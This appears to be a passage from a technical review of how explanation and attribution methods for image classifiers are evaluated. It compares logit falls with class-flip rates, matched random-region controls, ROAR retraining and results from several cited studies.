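According to the familiarity hypothesis, an unfamiliar image gets a low score mainly because familiar features are missing. If a covered region held those features, the drop in score is evidence about that region, even though covering it causes a distribution shift. The drop is misleading only to the extent that the fill also weakens features elsewhere, for example where an artificial edge disrupts the surrounding pattern. A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of removing the region's features from the effect of weakening others.

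Unfamiliarity does not always lower the top logit. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that unfamiliar images can also have long feature vectors, which raise the score, and *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable or adversarial images can activate a network's filters. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, treat overconfidence as the main danger of altered images, and cite a digit classifier that classified pure noise with 91% confidence. Kang and colleagues also found that adversarial images were an exception to the pattern they reported. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that some networks' outputs keep growing as inputs become stranger, while high-dimensional inputs and layers that limit the size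 of activations make outputs more likely to approach a constant.

In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), unfamiliar images had lower top logits and higher logits for the other classes, which narrowed the gap between them. An unfamiliar fill can therefore reduce the margin and the confidence as well as the top logit.

### Larger removals destroy more

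A larger region usually contains more features of every kind, and filling it makes the image less like those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5%. Because the pixels were chosen without any information about the network, the drop does not show which pixels it relied on.

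The shape of the removed area also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 30% of the area of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, and trained new networks on the altered images. Accuracy was 72.7% with scattered pixels removed and 43.8% with a rectangle removed. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the pixels left around a scattered gap preserve most of the missing content, but a rectangle can remove a whole wing.

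### Matched random regions

The remedy is to remove other regions from the same image. For each tested region $R$, the researcher draws $B$ random regions of the same area, fills them in the same way, and subtracts their average effect:

$$\text{excess}(R) = \Delta_c(R) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \Delta_c(R_b)$$

The comparison uses the same image and tracked class on both sides, so it cancels any fall that would occur wherever the fill was placed, whether from the selection effect, the unfamiliar fill or the size of the removal. The random regions also show how much the effect varies. If the tested region were no different from $B$ random ones, it would produce the largest fall with probability $1/(B+1)$, or about 5% when $B = 20$.

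In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) applied such a control to a network that detects polyps in colonoscopy images. They made five kinds of attribution map for 1,000 images of polyps. For each map, they replaced the top 20% of pixels with an average colour and measured the fall in the polyp logit. They then did the same with 20 random selections of equal area per image. The first results column covers the 172 images that the network scored at 0.90 or higher for "polyp".

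| Pixels removed | Mean logit fall, 172 high-scoring images | Mean logit fall, all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.798 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.672 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.518 | −0.600 |
| HiResCAM | 1.657 | 0.321 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.687 | −0.192 |
| Random | 1.906 | 0.562 |

In the high-scoring images, removing the pixels highlighted by each of the five maps lowered the logit, but random deletion (the last row) lowered it more. Without that comparison, the results would seem to support all five maps. The 95% confidence intervals for HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM overlap with the interval for random deletion, so the data do not establish that these two maps were worse than chance, but they give no sign that any map was better.

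The negative numbers are direct evidence that removing pixels does not always lower a logit. For four of the five maps, deleting the chosen pixels raised the polyp logit on average over all 1,000 images. The network's training may partly explain this. Of its 721 training images with polyps, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, whereas the 1,000 test images showed ordinary ones. Many of the test images got low scores, and the highlighted areas may have included evidence against "polyp".

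The two columns also fit the selection effect, in which picking images with high scores also picks images where chance details raised the "polyp" score. Random deletion lowered the scores of the high-scoring images by 1.906 on average, which implies an average drop of only 0.28 for the other 828. However, the high-scoring images may have contained more real evidence to lose, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

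The random control also has a weakness, because Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco specify the area of the random deletions but not their shape. Heat maps tend to highlight compact patches. If the random deletions are scattered grey pixels, they put artificial edges all over the image, which might disturb a network that has not been retrained more than a single patch does. The control region should therefore have the same shape as the tested one, preferably the same outline moved elsewhere in the image.

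Position can matter too, because photographers and endoscopists tend to centre what interests them. In the high-scoring images, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame peaked on the polyp more often than three of the five attribution maps did. If the tested region is central, random control regions drawn from the whole frame will often contain only background, so altering the tested region can easily lower the logit more than altering the controls does. Drawing some control regions from the same distance to the centre makes the test stricter.

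### Retraining as an alternative

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the unfamiliarity. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), fills the pixels that an attribution method scores highest in every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The fill is then familiar from training. If accuracy still drops, the replaced pixels must have held information useful for the task.

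Randomly removing 90% of pixels had reduced accuracy to 0.5%, but after retraining, accuracy was 63.53% with the same removal. Most of the original drop therefore did not come from a lack of usable information in the remaining pixels. In ROAR, three widely used attribution methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did worse than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that use the average squared gradient or the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better.

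Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. Their demonstration on artificial data shows why this matters. They generated 16 features, of which only four contained any signal about the answer, and removed the other 12 first. The model's performance fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they began removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR because the ranking was the worst possible. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a fitted model can use the 12 features without signal to cancel that noise in the other four. The original model did depend on those 12, even though a new model could perform well without them. ROAR measures what information the data contain, which can differ from what a particular classifier relies on.

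Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a paper from the AAAI-26 conference, make a similar criticism and identify a specific cause of distortion. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with negative scores survive. These can include parts of the object itself. A feature may raise the correct class's logit but raise its rivals' logits more, in which case it lowers the correct class's probability. In terms of its contributions $\xi_j$ to each logit, this happens when

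$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \mathbb{E}_{j \neq y}\!\left[e^{\xi_j}\right]$$

where the average weights the rival classes by their probabilities. The trees in the dog photograph are an example. They add 0.5 to the dog logit and 1.5 to the wolf logit, so the left-hand exponential is about 1.6 and the average on the right is more than 4. A map of the dog probability would score the trees negatively, ROAR would leave them in place, and a new network could learn to recognise dogs from them.

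Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the last layer so that the layers that extract the original classifier's features are preserved. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this method is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They pair the first test with a second that removes the pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area means the map separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones more clearly.

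On three small datasets, Integrated Gradients scored 72.5, 20.0 and 21.7, while plain gradients scored 26.0, −1.4 and −0.4. In the same experiments, both methods had again scored below random under ROAR. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 with a convolutional network but only 3.3 with a transformer. A version of it that averages over noisy inputs scored about 30 with both.

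The stronger argument for the new scheme is that it changes less of the classifier under test. Its ranking of Integrated Gradients first, as theory predicts, is weak support, because such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds for a given network, and the transformer result suggests that it sometimes does not. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, and found that this distinguished poorly between methods.

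Song and colleagues found another distortion in ROAR. Blurring an attribution map generally improved its score, although blurring cannot add information about the classifier. Blurred maps select connected patches, and removing a patch destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Controls therefore need to match the shape of the removed region even when the classifier is retrained.

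### What a fall beyond the control establishes

If removing a region lowers the class's logit more than removing random regions of the same size and shape with the same fill, that is evidence that the location matters to the class's score. The evidence is stronger if the difference persists with a second fill, because a fill can change some regions more than others. For example, a black patch changes the brightness of a pale dog far more than that of a dark hedge, and Teterwak and colleagues' results suggest that brightness can shift all the logits together.

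Even with this control, the change in a logit leaves out the rival classes. Suppose matched random regions lower the dog logit by 0.5 on average in the earlier example. Subtracting 0.5 from each region's drop leaves 1.5 for the sky, 1.0 for the ears, 0 for the trees and −0.6 for the collar. The sky still ranks first, and the collar, the only region whose removal changes the label, still ranks last. To test a region's effect on the decision, the researcher also has to compare its margin drop or rate of class flips with that of the control regions.

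## Counting class changes and same-class reductions

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues counted class flips and same-class reductions to evaluate xAiTrees, their method for making attribution maps. All the xAiTrees figures below come from the 2024 version of their work, *Reasoning with trees*. Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman published a revised version, *Explaining with Trees*, in a journal in 2026.

### The three counts

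For each image, the researchers hide the region that an explanation method marks as important. "Ch." is the class-change rate, "Same" is the share of images that keep their class with a reduced output, and "Total" is the sum of the two:

$$\text{Ch.} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Same} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i') = \hat{y}(x_i) \;\text{and}\; u(x_i') < u(x_i)\big]$$

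Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class the network predicts for image $x$, $u$ is the network's output for the original class, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Images not counted in Total kept their class, and their output for that class stayed the same or rose.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues rank methods first by Ch. and then by Same, saying that a higher Ch. means the regions are more representative of the class. The ranking also fits the argument that a fall in a logit is weak evidence about the decision, but they do not make that argument, and it does not appear in the abstract of the 2026 version.

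An image that changes class counts towards Ch. and can't also count towards Same. A method with a low Same may therefore have done well, if many images changed class, or badly, if hiding its regions had no harmful effect. Same rarely affects the ranking, since it only breaks ties on Ch.

### How xAiTrees chooses regions

The method first builds a tree of regions by starting from single pixels and merging similar neighbours until one region covers the whole image. Similarity can be based on the edges in the photograph or on an existing pixel-level attribution map. With an attribution map, the regions follow what the network responds to.

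It then hides each region above a minimum size in turn and scores the effect in one of two ways. The first score, Occ, is the absolute change in the output for one class. The second, CaOC, ranks a set of images by their output for the class and counts how many places the altered image moves. If a dog photograph has the tenth-highest dog output in the set and drops to sixtieth when its collar is hidden, the collar scores 50.

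Many overlapping regions get high scores, so xAiTrees looks for those that stand out from their neighbours in the tree. It lowers a threshold through the scores and records how far the threshold falls before each local peak merges with a higher one. Finally, each region inherits the importance of the larger regions that contain it. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a dog photographed with its owner. If eyes score highly in general, inheritance ranks the dog's eyes above the owner's because, of the two faces, only the dog's matters.

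Occ and CaOC each follow a single class without comparing it with the other classes, although CaOC does compare the image with other images. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues treat a large Occ value as a sign of a high impact on the model's decision, but a single logit is not enough to show that. Only the evaluation afterwards checks the decision.

### Equal totals, unequal flips

The researchers tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet18, on 512 photographs of cats and dogs and on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The networks were about 98% accurate on cats and dogs and 93% accurate on CIFAR-10. For every method except LIME, they hid the parts with the top 25% of scores. LIME selects its own segments, so it needed no cut-off.

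This table shows some of the 2024 results. "Occlusion" is the sliding-window method, and Ms-IV is an earlier method by the same group that also uses CaOC. In the xAiTrees variant names, "IG" and "BP" mean that the regions came from Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, which are both gradient-based maps. "TreeB" marks a different way of building the tree.

| Method | Cats and dogs, VGG-16: Total | Ch. | Same | CIFAR-10, ResNet18: Total | Ch. | Same |
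|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Ms-IV | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Tree-CaOC | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Tree-Occ | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| IG-Tree-Occ | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
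| BP-TreeB-Occ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

On cats and dogs with VGG-16, Occlusion and BP-TreeB-Occ have the same Total, 0.98, so they rate equally on whether hiding the region harmed the prediction. But hiding Occlusion's regions changed the class of about 26 of the 512 images, while hiding BP-TreeB-Occ's regions changed the class of about 323. This difference is far too large to be due to sampling. Both methods used the same network and images, so the original margins were identical and the difference must come from what each method hid.

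LIME and BP-TreeB-Occ show a smaller version of this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Both have a Total of 0.66, but the class changed for 29% of images with LIME and 41% with BP-TreeB-Occ.

The good results of the Occ variants also show that a logit change can help find regions even though it is weak evidence about the decision. This is least surprising for cats and dogs, because training pushes the logits of a two-logit network in opposite directions by equal amounts. A fall in one therefore usually comes with a rise in the other, and each logit roughly follows the margin. Even on CIFAR-10, where each class has nine rivals, the Occ variants flipped between 28% and 49% of the images.

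The highest figures probably overstate how well xAiTrees performs. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tried five sources for the regions, three ways of building the tree, two scores and four minimum sizes, 120 combinations in all. They picked the TreeB variants for the main comparison because that group performed best, and the best result from many combinations tends to be partly due to luck. However, they picked Tree-Occ and IG-Tree-Occ for their stability across region sizes, and these still reached 0.31 and 0.43 on cats and dogs with VGG-16, compared with 0.07 for the best of the older methods.

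Some of the other combinations did badly. With regions from Integrated Gradients and the TreeB construction, Ch. on VGG-16 fell from 0.33 to 0.12 as the minimum region grew from 200 to 500 pixels. On ResNet18 it fell from 0.17 to 0.04, below Occlusion's 0.06.

### How much each method hid

Grad-CAM has the highest Ch. on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, at 0.47, which puts it first under the ranking rule. However, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues report that it hid almost the entire image in most of these cases, so its flips are weak evidence of which part of the picture mattered. This probably happened because its maps came from the last convolutional layer, which divides a 32×32 image into very few cells.

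To detect this, they introduced the Pixel Impact Rate, which divides the fall in the original class's output by the number of hidden pixels:

$$\text{PIR} = \frac{z_{\hat{y}}(x) - z_{\hat{y}}(x')}{|R|}$$

where $|R|$ is the number of pixels in the hidden region. They then average it over the images. Hiding a larger area for the same effect lowers the rate. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, Grad-CAM's average was 0.38 per 1,000 pixels, the lowest of all the methods, compared with 1.19 for LIME, 9.47 for Occlusion and 24.7 for BP-TreeB-Occ.

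The same measure complicates the comparison between Occlusion and BP-TreeB-Occ on cats and dogs. With VGG-16, Occlusion's rate was 4.60 per 1,000 pixels and BP-TreeB-Occ's was 0.86. Occlusion found regions with about five times the effect per pixel on the class's output, but caused far fewer flips.

The obvious explanation is that Occlusion hid much less of each image. If it had hidden a quarter of every image, or about 12,500 of roughly 50,000 pixels, its rate would imply that the logit fell by more than 50 on average, which is implausibly large. "The top 25% of scores" therefore cannot mean a quarter of the area. It may mean every pixel whose score is within a certain distance of the highest one. The hidden area would then depend on the shape of the map, ranging from a few pixels for a map with one sharp peak to most of the image for a flat map.

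This weakens the case for BP-TreeB-Occ as the better explanation, because some of its 0.63 may come from larger masks. It does not affect the more basic result that the output can fall, and usually does, when the class stays the same. Occlusion reduced the output on 93% of images without changing the class.

The Pixel Impact Rate measures the fall in one class's output and leaves out the other classes, so it does not correct the flip count for area. It ranks regions of equal area in the same order as the fall in the logit. A better correction would compare the class-change rates of different methods when they hide the same area.

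The averages are also unstable. BP-TreeB-CaOC had the best rate on cats and dogs with VGG-16, 5.23 per 1,000 pixels, but its standard deviation was 35.9, almost seven times the average. With 512 images, that gives a standard error of about 1.6, so its lead over Occlusion's 4.60 could easily be chance. Dividing by area is likely to produce extreme values when masks are very small, and a few of these can dominate the average.

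### Keeping only the region

Hiding a region tests whether the classifier still predicts the same class without it. The inclusion test instead hides everything except the chosen region and counts how many images change class, so a low count is good. If the label is still "dog" when only the dog's face is visible, the face was enough for the decision.

The two tests can disagree. For example, a classifier may recognise a dog from either its face or its body alone. Hiding the face then does not change the label, even though the face passes the inclusion test.

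| Method | Class changes with only the region visible: cats and dogs, VGG-16 | Cats and dogs, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Tree-Occ | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| BP-TreeB-Occ | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

With VGG-16, BP-TreeB-Occ's regions were enough to keep the class of 96% of the cat and dog images, compared with 84% for LIME's. The two methods were much closer on CIFAR-10, where LIME did slightly better with ResNet18.

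Blank images provide a baseline for these figures. A network gives every blank image the same label, so if cats and dogs are equally common, about half the labels change. Occlusion's 0.47 and 0.50 are close to that, which suggests that its regions contained almost no information the network could use. This is consistent with the other evidence that the regions were small. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so blank images would change about 90% of its labels, and a figure of 0.47 there means that the visible part was still informative.

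Grad-CAM's perfect score of 0.00 on the inclusion test came from the same maps that covered nearly the whole image. A region that large does well in both tests, because hiding it destroys the picture and keeping it leaves the picture almost intact, which preserves the class. Of the measures in this evaluation, only the Pixel Impact Rate reveals that a region is oversized.

When Grad-CAM's region was hidden, only 47% of labels changed, although roughly 90% should have changed if most of the image was gone. Either the remaining pixels were unusually informative, or the masks varied widely from image to image.

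### What counts as a reduction

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues describe Same as the share of images that keep their class while a score falls, but they describe that score in two ways. The main text calls it "classification certainty", which seems to mean a probability. The caption to their results calls it the "output", which they define as the vector of logits before softmax.

For the dog photograph, Same and Total depend on whether the count uses logits or confidence. Of the four removals, only the collar changes the class. The other three lower the dog logit, so all three would count towards Same with logits. With confidence, only the ears would count, because covering the sky leaves the confidence unchanged and covering the trees raises it. Total would be four out of four with logits and two out of four with confidence. Ch. would be one out of four either way.

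The Pixel Impact Rate suggests that the researchers used logits rather than probabilities. For Tree-Occ on CIFAR-10, they ignored regions smaller than 64 pixels. A probability can fall by at most 1, so the fall per pixel could be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. The average they report with VGG-16 is 0.0605, which must come from logits unless some masks were smaller than the minimum region. Same may also use logits, but this does not prove it. If it does, Same counts logit falls among images whose decision did not change, and it has all the weaknesses of a single logit.

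Same does not measure how far the output falls, whichever output it uses. A drop in confidence from 0.952 to 0.951 counts as much as a drop to 0.729. Small falls are easy to produce, since the output would fall for about half of the images that kept their class even if hiding a region only pushed it up or down at random.

Some of the results are close to that level. With Occlusion on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, 83% of images kept their class and 44% of all images kept it with a reduced output, so the output fell for 53% of the images that kept their class. On cats and dogs with VGG-16, the figure was 98%. Random pushes in both directions cannot explain that result, but an unfamiliar fill or the selection effect still could.

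A control that masks random regions of the same size and shape would help to separate these explanations, but none of the methods in the comparison chooses its regions at random. It is therefore unclear how much of Occlusion's 0.93 depends on where it placed the mask, or how many of BP-TreeB-Occ's flips a random region would have caused. Same is also hard to compare between methods because each method leaves a different set of images unflipped.

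### A threshold for lost confidence

An earlier measure sets a minimum size for the fall. The Impact Score comes from Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019), in *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, who wanted to judge explanations by the network's own behaviour. Until then, most evaluations had relied on people looking at heat maps and judging whether they seemed reasonable. The score is the share of images on which removing the marked region either changes the class or cuts the confidence to half its original value or less:

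$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i') \neq \hat{y}(x_i) \;\text{or}\; p(x_i') \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(x_i)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. A strict variant drops the second condition and counts only changes of class, so it equals the class-change rate. Subtracting the strict score from the full one gives the share of images that kept their class but lost at least half their confidence.

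Of the four removals from the dog photograph, only removing the collar would count. Covering the ears lowers the confidence from 0.952 to 0.729, which is still well above half the original value. The score leaves out trivial drops, but it also leaves out the ears, which accounted for two thirds of the dog class's lead.

In a two-class problem, the confidence condition adds almost no cases beyond class flips. The winning class always has a probability of at least one half, so confidence can fall to half its original value without a flip only if the classifier started completely certain and ended in an exact tie. The Impact Score and its strict variant would therefore be practically identical on the cat and dog photographs.

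Lin and colleagues tested four explanation methods on 410 photographs that ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, had correctly assigned to one of ImageNet's many classes. Two of the methods, SHAP and Expected Gradients, approximate Shapley values. These values divide a result among its contributors by averaging how much each one adds to different combinations of the others.

| Method | Class changed (strict score) | Class changed or half the confidence lost (Impact Score) | Difference |
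|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 35.12% | 38.05% | 2.93 points |
| SHAP | 40.24% | 44.15% | 3.91 points |
| Expected Gradients | 47.80% | 51.22% | 3.42 points |
| GSInquire | 50.73% | 76.10% | 25.37 points |

The methods rank in the same order on both scores, but GSInquire's lead over Expected Gradients is 25 points on the Impact Score and only 3 on the strict one. Removing GSInquire's regions changed the class of 208 of the 410 photographs, and removing those of Expected Gradients changed 196, a difference that could well be chance. GSInquire's large lead on the Impact Score comes from 104 other photographs, on which the network's confidence fell by at least half but the class stayed the same. Each of the other three methods had between 12 and 16 such photographs.

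The abstract gives only the combined scores and presents them as measures of impact on the network's decision-making. A reader could easily take the 76% to mean that the decision changed on three quarters of the images, when it changed on half. Two of the researchers, Shafiee and Wong, also helped develop GSInquire, which is a reason to show the two components side by side. Lin and colleagues do report both in their results, so readers can do the subtraction. As with xAiTrees, the comparison includes no random regions.

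The direction of the change matters. In one of their example photographs, removing the region SHAP marked as critical made the network more confident in its original class.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues created decisions with a known cause. They pasted an adversarial patch, a small picture designed to force a particular wrong answer, onto the photographs and kept those on which it worked. Then they checked how often removing each method's regions changed the wrong answer, and how much those regions overlapped with the patch. They calculated overlap by dividing the area shared by the region and the patch by the total area the two cover.

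With the largest patches, removing SHAP's regions changed the class of about 43% of images, although the regions' average overlap with the patch was only 2.9%. Removing GSInquire's regions changed the class of about 69%, with an overlap of 17.3%. A flip rate can therefore be high even when the regions match the known cause poorly. However, the low overlap does not show that SHAP marked the wrong place, because a small region entirely inside the patch also has a low overlap, and hiding a small part of a patch may be enough to disable it.

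In this experiment, every figure printed for the Impact Score is equal to or lower than the corresponding figure for the strict variant. The two column headings are probably swapped, because every image that meets the strict condition also meets the looser one, so the Impact Score cannot be lower. The swap does not affect the comparison. The two scores never differ by more than 1.3 points, which suggests that when the classifier's confidence on these patched images fell by half, the predicted class nearly always changed as well.

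### Flip rates and human readers

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps to find a fault in a classifier. They trained three ResNet18 networks, each on a different skewed set of photographs. The first set had all kinds of dogs but only cats on cushions, the second had all kinds of cats but only dogs with grids, and the third had all kinds of dogs but only cats with humans. For each network, 34 volunteers looked at explanations of the same five images and wrote down what they thought the highlighted areas showed. More than half were not experts in AI.

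For each method, the next table shows both the share of volunteers who named the planted bias and the class-change rate on the ordinary cat and dog photographs, also with ResNet18.

| Method | Ch., ordinary network | Named the cushion | Named the grid | Named the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.06 | 5.9% | 0.0% | 32.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| LIME | 0.07 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 35.3% |
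| Tree-Occ | 0.35 | 2.9% | 39.4% | 12.1% |
| Tree-CaOC | 0.22 | 18.8% | 46.9% | 36.4% |
| IG-Tree-Occ | 0.32 | 0.0% | 31.3% | 18.2% |
| IG-Tree-CaOC | 0.21 | 0.0% | 26.5% | 39.4% |

Tree-Occ and Tree-CaOC give the most direct comparison, because they build regions in the same way and differ only in how they score them. Tree-Occ flipped the class of more images, but more volunteers named the bias from Tree-CaOC's maps in all three cases. Volunteers also named the bias towards humans almost three times as often from LIME's maps as from Tree-Occ's, although LIME's class-change rate was only 0.07.

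The researchers credit Tree-CaOC's success to its use of context from other images. This is plausible, since CaOC scores a region by hiding it and measuring how far the image moves in a ranking of many images. A cushion that appears with every cat in the training set may strongly affect that ranking.

The evidence is thin, though. In the cushion test, 18.8% and 2.9% correspond to about six people and one person. The class-change rates also come from a network without the planted biases, so the table compares how each method behaves on one classifier with how useful it is on three others.

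Whether people can name the bias is also a separate question from how much the classifier depends on it. With Grad-CAM, 97% of the volunteers thought the maps for the cushion network highlighted the animal. The study counts this as a failure to reveal the bias, but the network may have learned to recognise cats and used the cushion only a little, in which case the maps were right. A researcher could test this by hiding the cushions in photographs that the network labels "cat", hiding matched regions elsewhere in the same photographs, and comparing how often the label changes in each case.

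## What studies find when they report both measures

In the clearest comparison of the two measures, nearly every logit fell while almost half of the labels stayed the same. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, used generated images of a main subject and a secondary object. ResNet-50 assigned most of these images to a designated target class. The researchers drew a box around the secondary object and painted the box pure white except where it overlapped the subject. They could do this for 1,163 of 1,200 images.

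The target logit fell in 1,143 of the 1,163 images (98.3%). The target had been the top class in 1,130 images and lost that place in 597 of them (52.8%). It remained the top class in the other 533. The logit fell in all but 20 images overall, so it fell in at least 513 of these 533.

A researcher who looked only at the logits would conclude that the white area mattered in practically every image, while one who looked only at the labels would conclude that it mattered in about half. Both can be right, because the first conclusion is about evidence for the class and the second is about the classifier's decision.

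The 98.3% counts any fall in the logit, however small, and Jiang and colleagues did not whiten a matched random region for comparison. The logit tended to fall more when more of the object was whitened (rank correlation 0.774), but this could be because of the object's content or because more of the image was destroyed. The target class was no longer the predicted class in 54.6% of images when the object belonged to that class and in 51.0% when it did not. That difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the object's identity mattered.

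### Flips that depend on one score

Score changes and flips agree more closely when the decision depends on a single score. An object detector, for example, locates objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score, and its user accepts detections above a chosen threshold. A flip then means that no accepted detection remains, whatever the scores for other classes.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, tested a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used the 44 test images in which it had found a seal with at least 0.40 confidence. A generative model then edited these in three ways: it filled the seals' outlines with ice or water, tried to replace the seals with boats, or created new backgrounds for the original seals.

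The researchers set any confidence below 0.40 to zero before calculating the average drop, so a flip counts as a drop equal to the image's whole original confidence. The last column below estimates how much of the average drop came from flips, assuming that the flipped images started at the overall average confidence of 0.696.

| Edit | Edited images | Flip rate | Mean confidence drop | Drop due to flips (estimate) |
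|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals removed | 44 | 81.8% | 0.588 | 0.569 |
| Seals replaced | 44 | 59.1% | 0.451 | 0.411 |
| New background | 660 | 6.4% | 0.031 | 0.044 |

Removal has the largest effect on both measures, and new backgrounds have the smallest. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because most of the drop in confidence comes from the same images that flipped. For new backgrounds, the drop estimated from the flips alone is larger than the measured drop. Either confidence rose slightly on the images that did not flip, or the images that flipped started with below-average confidence.

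The zeros also make one reported result misleading. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues give 0.108 as the mean confidence on the eight images where detections remained after removal, but no accepted detection can score below 0.40. The figure fits an average over all 44 images, with the 36 that had no remaining detection counted as zero. The mean for the eight would then be about 0.59, a drop of only about 0.10. *On Thin Ice* (2025), another conservation-monitoring study, avoids this confusion by defining a separate average for the cases that stay above the threshold.

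The flip rates are still good evidence that the detector relies on the seals. New backgrounds changed most of each photograph but rarely removed the detection, so how much of the image changed cannot explain the 81.8% flip rate. The effect did vary by background, though. Beaches suppressed detections in 31.8% of images, and office or city scenes in almost none.

The 59.1% for the boat edits is harder to interpret because it mixes two kinds of edit. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in ten of those. The other 24 removed the seal without adding a boat.

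*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a classifier of photographic composition. Its labels include "diagonal" and "rule of thirds", and one photograph can have several. A flip means the score for one label falls from above 0.5 to below it, even if no other label changes. Three experts had marked the regions that made each label apt, and the researchers tested removing those regions, random areas of the same size, or one of seven other selections. They filled each removed area with either the image's average colour or a blurred copy of the image.

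| Area removed | Share of image | Logit fall, average colour | Flips, average colour | Logit fall, blur | Flips, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 4.08 | 76.1% | 2.31 | 26.2% |
| Regions predicted by a trained network | 31.6% | 2.80 | 28.3% | 1.16 | 11.7% |
| Edge-based selection | 32.5% | 2.25 | 23.1% | 1.10 | 9.4% |
| Experts' regions | 28.3% | 2.03 | 21.0% | 1.02 | 9.7% |
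| Random area | 28.3% | 0.38 | 3.5% | 0.16 | 1.7% |

When removed areas are filled with the average colour, the logit drop and the flip rate rank all nine selections in the same order. With blur, only the experts' regions and the edge-based selection swap places, and their flip rates differ by 0.2 points. With the average colour, removing the experts' regions lowered the logit 5.4 times as much as removing random areas and caused 6.0 times as many flips, so the two measures also agree about the control.

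The two measures differ, however, on the size of the effect. Removing the experts' regions lowered the logit by 2.03 on average, but 79% of the labels remained. Removing the whole image instead of only the trained network's regions increased the logit fall by less than 50% but raised the flip rate from 28.3% to 76.1%. This would make sense if many labels started far enough above the threshold to stay above it after a moderate fall but not after a larger one. Even so, almost a quarter of the labels remained when the whole photograph was replaced with a single flat colour, which suggests that the network assigns some labels even when no composition is visible.

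### Similar logit falls, different flip rates

In a classifier with many competing classes, the two measures can differ more. Sharma's aircraft study shows this well.

Sharma chose the regions to blur with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the classifier's internal responses as combinations of many features, only a few of which are strongly active at once. Sharma selected eight features that seemed to correspond to recognisable aircraft parts and, for each one, used the 50 image patches that activated it most. Each patch came from a seven-by-seven grid, and Sharma blurred either the patch alone or the three-by-three block around it.

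Blurring a single patch lowered the true class's logit by 0.478 on average, six times as much as blurring a random patch, but changed the predicted class in only 1.5% of cases. The patches would therefore seem to matter if only the logits were reported, but hardly at all if only the class flips were. Blurring the larger block lowered the logit by 4.503 and changed the class in 22.0% of cases, more than blurring random blocks did (1.074 and 4.5%). This is evidence that the larger blur affects the classifier's decision as well as the logit.

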